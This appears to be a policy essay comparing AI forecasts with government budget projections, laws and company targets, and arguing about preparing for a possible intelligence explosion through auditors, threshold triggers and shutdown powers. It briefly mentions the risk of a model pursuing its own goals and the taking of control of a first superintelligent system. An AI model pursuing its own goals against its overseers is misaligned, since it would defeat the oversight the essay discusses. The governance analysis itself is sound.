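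Superforecasters have been too cautious about AI, and subject experts less so. Company leaders have tended to predict changes too early, at least in their best-known claims about the world outside their companies. Benjamin Todd found that leaders were only slightly too optimistic over 18 months, which is compatible with this because a claim can miss its deadline by only a year or so. In 2024, for example, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and AI solved one in 2026. His forecast has a squared error of 0.36, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters, who gave a 2.3% chance of a gold-standard result at the Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved.

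A more important error for judging a phase shift concerns changes of pace. People overreacted to o3, a single jump, and then underreacted when the trend became steeper. These are the doubling times implied by forecasts of METR's time horizon:

| Forecast | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 5.6 months |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 7.1 months |
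| Latest measured trend | 3.6 months |

All three expected progress to slow towards its older rate, but the faster rate lasted. Expecting a slowdown is usually wise when a trend rests on little data, and it would have worked well if reasoning models had sped up progress only temporarily. The record therefore supports extrapolating the recent trend over a year or so, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict when the trend will change again.

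Hindsight affects even careful grading. In February 2026, *AI 2027* looked too fast, but by November its authors' later forecasts looked too slow. Reviews written during a burst of progress will favour people who predicted rapid progress, and so will the choice of which old predictions to revisit. Many of the graders also had a stake in the result. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Cotra graded themselves, and Epoch AI wrote its review with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest. It is somewhat reassuring that they published many of their own errors, but they also chose the categories and decided which predictions still counted.

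Hardly any of the settled questions were about whether AI would accelerate its own development. The closest was in METR's small 2025 survey, where experts gave a 20% chance that the pace of AI progress would soon triple. A tripling is at the top of the range METR considers plausible for Anthropic today.

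## What governments, international bodies and companies plan for

Governments and companies have to plan before forecasters have a better record. Anyone who writes a ten-year budget has to guess how much AI will add to growth, and lawmakers who delay a law assume it will still fit the technology when it takes effect. In late 2026, most official economic plans assumed that AI would change the economy gradually over a decade or so, but OpenAI was aiming to have an automated AI researcher in less than a year and a half.

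### Official economic projections

The US Congress works from projections by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). In February 2026, CBO added 0.1 percentage points a year to its forecast of productivity growth between 2026 and 2036 to account for AI, according to the think tank AEI. That compounds to about 1% over ten years, which matches the figure Fortune (2026) reports for extra output from AI in 2036. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the whole economy will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, while the Trump administration expects 3%.

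At 1.8% a year, the US economy doubles in 39 years. Without the contribution from AI, it would take 41. Even at the administration's 3%, doubling would take 23 years. Paul Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff was a doubling within four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year.

CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so a low figure doesn't prove that it has ruled out fast AI. If there is a 95% chance that AI adds 0.1 points a year to growth and a 5% chance that it adds 5 points, the median is 0.1 points but the average is about 0.35. A median is a reasonable basis for a budget, as long as somebody also plans for the 5% case.

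Some economists think even 0.1 points is premature. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026) summarises a paper by Philip Luck of the think tank CSIS, who attributes the recent rise in US productivity to companies shedding staff they had kept during the pandemic. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also think the rise probably has causes that predate generative AI.

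Each 0.1 percentage point of productivity growth changes US deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. If the recent rise in that growth fades completely, the government may have to borrow up to $2.2 trillion more. By coincidence, *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt* (Bove, 2026) gives the same figure as a possible saving from AI. Longer lifespans, a shrinking workforce and an AI arms race could offset some of that saving.

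In its latest *Economic and fiscal outlook*, published on 28 October 2026, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts that productivity growth will slow to 0.7% in 2027 because of high energy prices and recover to 1.1% by 2031. The OBR still expects total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra equipment and hours of work can't explain, to grow by 0.8% a year by 2030.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) looked for signs of AI's effect in UK data and found them hard to interpret. In September, 30% of businesses used some form of AI, up from 15% two years earlier. Output per worker in information and communication has grown by 7.6% a year since late 2024, but growth has also sped up in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably has much less effect.

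A year earlier, the OBR estimated that AI could add as much as 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). It expected most of the effect in the second half of that period, too late for a five-year forecast to capture. The estimate came out alongside the OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025), which includes alternative scenarios as well as the central forecast.

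The October outlook also estimates that annual borrowing could be £50 billion lower if productivity growth were half a percentage point higher than forecast, or £40 billion higher if growth were half a point lower. The half-point gain in the faster case is smaller than the effect the OBR thought AI might eventually have.

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) uses its past forecast errors to estimate the uncertainty in its growth forecasts. On that basis, it puts the chance that the UK economy will grow by more than 2.25% in 2027 at one in five. It acknowledges that this method assumes future errors will resemble past ones. AI did not automate most office work in any of the years those errors come from, so the OBR's range does not account for that possibility.

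Official forecasts also take a long time to prepare. The OBR finished its main economic forecast, excluding the effects of the budget, seven weeks before publication. METR's audit of Anthropic came out eight days after the OBR published its forecast, and the AI Futures Project then brought its dates forward by about a year. Those dates may prove wrong, but the OBR can't keep up with changes like this when it updates its forecast twice a year.

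The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects more from AI. Its head, Georgieva (2026), wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could raise world growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade. That would make the world economy about 5% larger by 2036 than it would otherwise be. Georgieva asked governments to re-examine their medium-term plans because AI could raise growth while shrinking the wages they tax. She has described AI's effect on jobs as "a slow moving tsunami, but a tsunami nonetheless".

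The same week, the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, assuming that the boom in demand for AI would moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). That assumption is about spending, and AI could keep improving even if spending on chips and data centres levels off. But if compute for experiments is a bottleneck, weaker investment would eventually slow research too. A separate table of scenario results in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) covers commodity and bond markets.

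### Scenarios with faster AI

IMF staff have looked at a much faster case outside the official forecast. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 exercise in which about 50 IMF staff and outside experts worked through two five-year scenarios. Both assume AI will be able to do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. In the baseline scenario, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slow adoption. In the other, "runaway diffusion", companies adopt AI quickly across the economy and many people lose their jobs.

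The runaway scenario is good for growth but could badly strain government budgets. Governments would collect less tax on wages just as more people needed benefits. Taxing companies more might not make up the difference, because companies can move their profits abroad. Countries that buy AI from elsewhere would be worst off, because they could not tax much of the profit.

Government debt could become a problem even before AI raises output. If investors expect very fast growth, interest rates may rise straight away, and indebted governments would pay more to borrow before they saw any extra revenue. Barhoumi and colleagues note that current interest rates give little sign that investors expect such growth.

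The exercise is seriously limited as a guide to a phase shift because AI reaches the same level of ability in both scenarios, and only the speed of adoption differs. Participants therefore didn't test what happens if AI itself improves faster than expected. Barhoumi and colleagues do discuss AI that automates AI research, but they conclude that an intelligence explosion isn't inevitable, because of diminishing returns and the need to validate new ideas.

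Other bodies consider different rates of AI progress. In early 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, set out four paths to 2030 in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also considers anything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration plausible by 2030. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, including one called "AI Disappoints". The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) uses an illustrative scenario to show that AI could greatly change global growth, and stresses the uncertainty.

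It is hard to know how much difference such scenarios make. Barhoumi and colleagues insist that governments can't assume a single baseline for AI, but a finance ministry has to put one growth rate into its budget, and officials can read every scenario and still use the same number as before. A scenario is more useful if it leads to a particular decision, such as how to pay benefits if income tax receipts fall by a fifth.

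### Laws and public bodies

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act became law in August 2024, and the rules for companies that develop those models took effect a year later. Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Under its proposal, the rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and by August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

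On those dates, the high-risk rules would start six and a half to seven and a half years after the Commission proposed them. At the original pace of one doubling every seven months, AI time horizons would double more than 11 times in that period, growing over 2,000-fold. Rules about hiring or medical devices may still make sense after that much change, because they concern what people use AI for, but a rule that depends on what the best AI can do would probably be out of date.

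Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged US AI companies to police themselves on safety. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

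The SAFE AI Act goes furthest toward controlling the pace of AI progress. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. But it is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

The US defence authorisation law passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI. The committee has to consider how advanced AI might develop, up to and including AGI, and what the armed forces should do about it. It must report to Congress by the end of January 2027 and closes at the end of that year. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, the committee will close around the time a company first has AI that can replace its researchers.

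### Company targets and obligations

AI companies plan on much shorter timelines. OpenAI says it met its September 2026 goal of an automated research intern, and its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company can set an ambitious target to motivate staff or impress investors and loses little by missing it. But OpenAI presumably wouldn't organise its research around a date it thought was absurd.

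Anthropic has also tied some of its obligations to the speed of AI progress. Under the March 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would need, at a minimum, security good enough to stop hostile governments from stealing it. Anthropic also expected to have to make a case that the risks from such a model pursuing its own goals were acceptable. It has since rewritten the policy, and by November 2026 it thought it might be about to meet the new version's acceleration threshold. Security good enough to keep out hostile governments takes a long time to build, so a company that starts only when it crosses the threshold will not have it in time.

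On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He thought AI's growing ability to build its successors had to be "pursued very carefully, if at all", and wanted outside evaluators working inside the leading companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving evaluators the same sort of access as employees.

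Anthropic itself was speeding up at the time, according to METR's audit. A company that slows down alone mostly gives up its lead and may hardly change the overall pace, so Amodei's proposal depends on what competitors and governments do.

People from rival companies have asked for similar help. A paper by Chan and colleagues, from the research institute GovAI, lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic as co-authors (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, though they don't think an intelligence explosion is certain.

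### A law passed in June 2027

The SAFE AI Act is still a draft. If Congress passed something like it in June 2027, which would be quick, most of it would take effect in December 2028 after an 18-month delay.

On a fast forecast, the law takes effect too late to affect the first AI that can replace a company's researchers. Several of the AI Futures Project's methods put this AI, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), in about September 2027, 15 months before the law takes effect. OpenAI's target date is nine months before the law takes effect. Jack Clark's forecast of AI research with no human involvement has a deadline of the end of 2028, only weeks after the law takes effect.

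On a slow forecast, the delay hardly matters. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which leaves more than 11 years to enforce the law, find its mistakes and amend it. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) expects AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century. In either case, 18 months gives the new regulator time to hire people who understand the technology, which will probably make the law better.

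Even without an intelligence explosion, AI could also change a great deal during the delay. The table starts from a 50% time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and compares the latest doubling time with the older, longer one.

| Date | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| June 2027, when the law passes | About 150 hours | 80 hours |
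| December 2028, when it takes effect | About 4,900 hours | About 480 hours |

At the faster pace, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person about a month when Congress passed the law, and two and a half years when the regulator started work. Even at the slower pace, the length of these tasks would grow from two weeks to 12 weeks. Extrapolating this far is risky, but any law that lists specific capabilities would need a way to update the list.

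Cutting the delay from 18 months to six would bring the law's start forward to December 2027. This would matter for the first SAR only if it arrives during the 12 months saved. For someone who sees a 20% chance of that happening in 2028, the shorter delay makes the law 20 percentage points more likely to be in force on time. Someone who puts the chance at 2% should prefer the extra year of preparation, unless very little would be lost without it.

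A late law could still do some good, since companies will keep building new models after the first SAR. It would do less good if the first few months determine most of what follows. Chan and colleagues fear this could happen, writing that once an explosion begins "the window for action may close".

### Plans and forecasts side by side

| Date | Plan or forecast | Published | What it assumes or predicts about AI |
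|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | US defence committee's report | December 2025 | Advanced AI, possibly AGI, is worth a year's study |
| 2027 | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR is likely |
| December 2027 to August 2028 | EU rules for high-risk uses, under the Commission's proposal | November 2025 | Rules on particular uses can wait for standards |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's target | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher |
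| End of 2028 | Clark | May 2026 | At least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement |
| December 2028 | SAFE AI Act, if passed in June 2027 | Late 2026 | Government can take 18 months to prepare |
| 2030 | OECD's four paths | Early 2026 | Anything from a stall to acceleration |
| Early 2030s | Barhoumi and colleagues | April 2026 | AI can do a wide range of mental and manual tasks |
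| 2031 | OBR | October 2026 | UK productivity grows by 1.1% a year |
| 2033 | Metaculus median | February 2026 | AGI, including robotics |
| 2036 | CBO | February 2026 | AI has raised US output by 1% |
| About 2036 | Georgieva | October 2026 | AI has added about half a point a year to world growth |
| 2040 | Erdil's median | November 2026 | Full automation |
| 2047 to 2050 | LEAP medians | Spring 2026 | AGI in non-physical work, if it arrives before 2100 |

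The economic projections don't necessarily contradict the forecasts of SAR in 2027. A company could automate its AI research that year while hospitals, banks and builders took a decade to change how they work. But Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would very probably raise US output by more than 1% by 2036, unless governments kept companies from using it. So unless these forecasters are badly wrong, the budget projections leave out an outcome that is about as likely as not.

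The laws and the company targets are closer together than they may appear in the table. Several important dates fall within about 12 months of each other in 2028, so a one-year delay to either the laws or the targets would change which comes first.

### The case for preparing now

Many useful preparations take years. A regulator has to recruit experts, and countries that want to limit AI development together need ways to check that the others comply. Nobody can develop these in the few months that an intelligence explosion might last. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to start before they know whether an explosion will happen.

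One proposal divides the work into three parts. First, governments would monitor AI development by placing auditors inside companies and requiring reports on how much AI research AI does, how fast models are improving and whether AI makes high-stakes research decisions. Second, they would develop ways to steer or stop dangerous work, including the option to shut down risky experiments. Third, they would prepare for the consequences, for example with emergency plans for major cyberattacks, biological incidents and sudden job losses.

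In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that can do research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, about new weapons, resources in space or the moral status of digital beings. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving all of these decisions to superintelligent AI, even though it would presumably make them better, because some of the problems will arise before such AI exists and some opportunities to deal with them will already have passed. For example, rules about who may control the first superintelligent system would be of little use if people agreed on them only after someone had taken control.

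The argument also relies on the fact that preparing for an explosion that never happens would waste some money, while failing to prepare for one that does happen could do enormous damage. Suppose preparations cost 1 unit and would prevent half of a loss of 40 units. They are worth making if the chance of that loss is above 5%. A much more drastic policy that costs 10 units and prevents the same amount is worth adopting only if the chance is above 50%.

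People with very different forecasts can therefore agree on the cheaper measures. Suppose an intelligence explosion would bring the loss in the example. Erdil, who puts the chance of one within three years at 10% to 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts it at over 50%, should then both want the first policy, but only Kokotajlo should want the second. (In practice an explosion might turn out well, which lowers the chance of the loss and makes both policies harder to justify.)

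### The case against costly commitments

Anyone can abuse the arithmetic above to justify an expensive policy by imagining a big enough disaster, and nobody knows whether the policy would prevent half of it. The costs may also be higher than they appear. Participants in the IMF's workshop warned that badly designed rules could slow the spread of useful AI and strengthen the largest companies, which can most easily afford to comply.

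Preparing early can also mean preparing for the wrong thing. When the European Commission first drafted the AI Act, it couldn't have known that general-purpose chatbots would soon be the main subject of debate. Waiting for better information is valuable when the technology is changing quickly.

The forecasts are an unreliable basis for large commitments. A planner who followed the AI Futures Project would have moved every date later during 2025, then moved them earlier at least twice in 2026. If a government announced emergency measures for 2027 and nothing unusual happened, it would probably find it harder to convince the public of a later warning, even if that warning was correct.

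Private companies have already committed large sums to AI. Georgieva reports that the largest cloud-computing companies' share of new investment-grade bonds has risen from less than 1% to 10% in two years. These companies also invest in AI developers, which then buy computing power from them. If AI revenue falls short of expectations, the losses could spread well beyond the technology industry. She wants regulators to use their existing rules on capital and concentration to contain that risk.

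When governments apply the asymmetry argument, the cautious assumption depends on what they are planning. Security and emergency planners are being cautious when they assume that AI will improve quickly, but a cautious budget assumes little extra growth, because a government that spends the gains in advance is left with the debt if they don't arrive. Even if they do arrive, the IMF's runaway scenario suggests that tax revenue could suffer. A finance ministry could therefore reasonably budget for 0.1 percentage points of extra growth while another ministry prepares for SAR in 2027.

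### Triggers tied to measurements

Governments could pass laws now that grant powers only when some measurement crosses a threshold, which would avoid having to choose a date. If progress is slow, the powers go unused and impose little burden. Anthropic's acceleration threshold works this way, though the company sets the threshold and mostly judges for itself whether it has crossed it.

The threshold has to allow for the time it takes to respond. Suppose a government wants strong security in place before AI reaches a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of human work. The table shows the time horizon at which the government has to start putting that security in place.

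| Time needed to respond | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 62 hours | About 340 hours |
| 3 months | About 1,120 hours | About 1,490 hours |

If the response takes 18 months, the right threshold depends heavily on how fast AI improves. A cautious government would choose 62 hours, which the best models will probably reach early in 2027 if AI keeps improving at its latest pace. If progress then slows to the older pace, the government will have acted many months too soon. If a government does most of the work in advance and the response takes only three months, the threshold is similar at either pace, and the government can wait much longer before deciding. So preparing early is useful even for people who don't want to act on uncertain forecasts.

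A time horizon written into law would be hard to measure. METR already struggles to test tasks that take people more than a few days, and testing for a threshold of 1,120 hours would require tasks that take a skilled person over six months. A regulator would probably have to use other signs too, such as the share of research that AI does with only high-level supervision. But companies calculate that share themselves and can define supervision differently.

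A single threshold also works poorly when measurements are uncertain. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A law that took effect at 2 would not apply, although the true figure could easily be higher. One solution is to impose lighter duties once the top of the interval passes the threshold, and heavier ones once the bottom does. Given METR's estimate, the law would then require extra reporting and more auditors, but it wouldn't restrict development until the whole interval was above 2.

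A company close to an expensive threshold also has an incentive to interpret its own data cautiously, which makes disputes like the one over Anthropic's August risk report more likely. Amodei and Altman both say they support having evaluators inside the company, but these evaluators would help only if the company couldn't choose what they report. Letting the company end their access at will would also be risky.

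### Plans for both early and late arrival

Mowshowitz argues that a plan isn't good if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback in case they take longer.

Many current plans would not take effect soon enough. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay is too long unless Congress lets the most urgent parts start at once. For example, auditors could begin work within weeks under a temporary arrangement while the regulator wrote detailed safety standards. Plans also need to last long enough. A one-year emergency pause with no provision for renewal might expire before the most dangerous systems existed.

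Some measures are reasonably useful whether AI progress is fast or slow. Better defences against cyberattacks help even if AI stops improving. Barhoumi and colleagues favour benefit systems that can expand quickly and depend less on a person's job, which would also help in an ordinary recession. Reporting rules for AI companies cost little, and if progress is slow they will produce the long series of comparable data that forecasters lack.

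Dormant powers are harder to judge. If AI develops slowly, a regulator with nothing to do for ten years may lose its best staff, and a later government could use its powers for another purpose. Regular exercises and a requirement that Congress periodically renew the powers would reduce both risks, though Congress might let them lapse just before they were needed.

Mowshowitz hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company builds it in 2027, so he wants more time. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody substantially slows AI development, so a deliberate slowdown would also change the dates everyone is planning for. A slowdown would last only if companies and countries could check that their rivals had slowed down too. Chan and colleagues want work on those checks to begin now, before any government has decided whether to use them.
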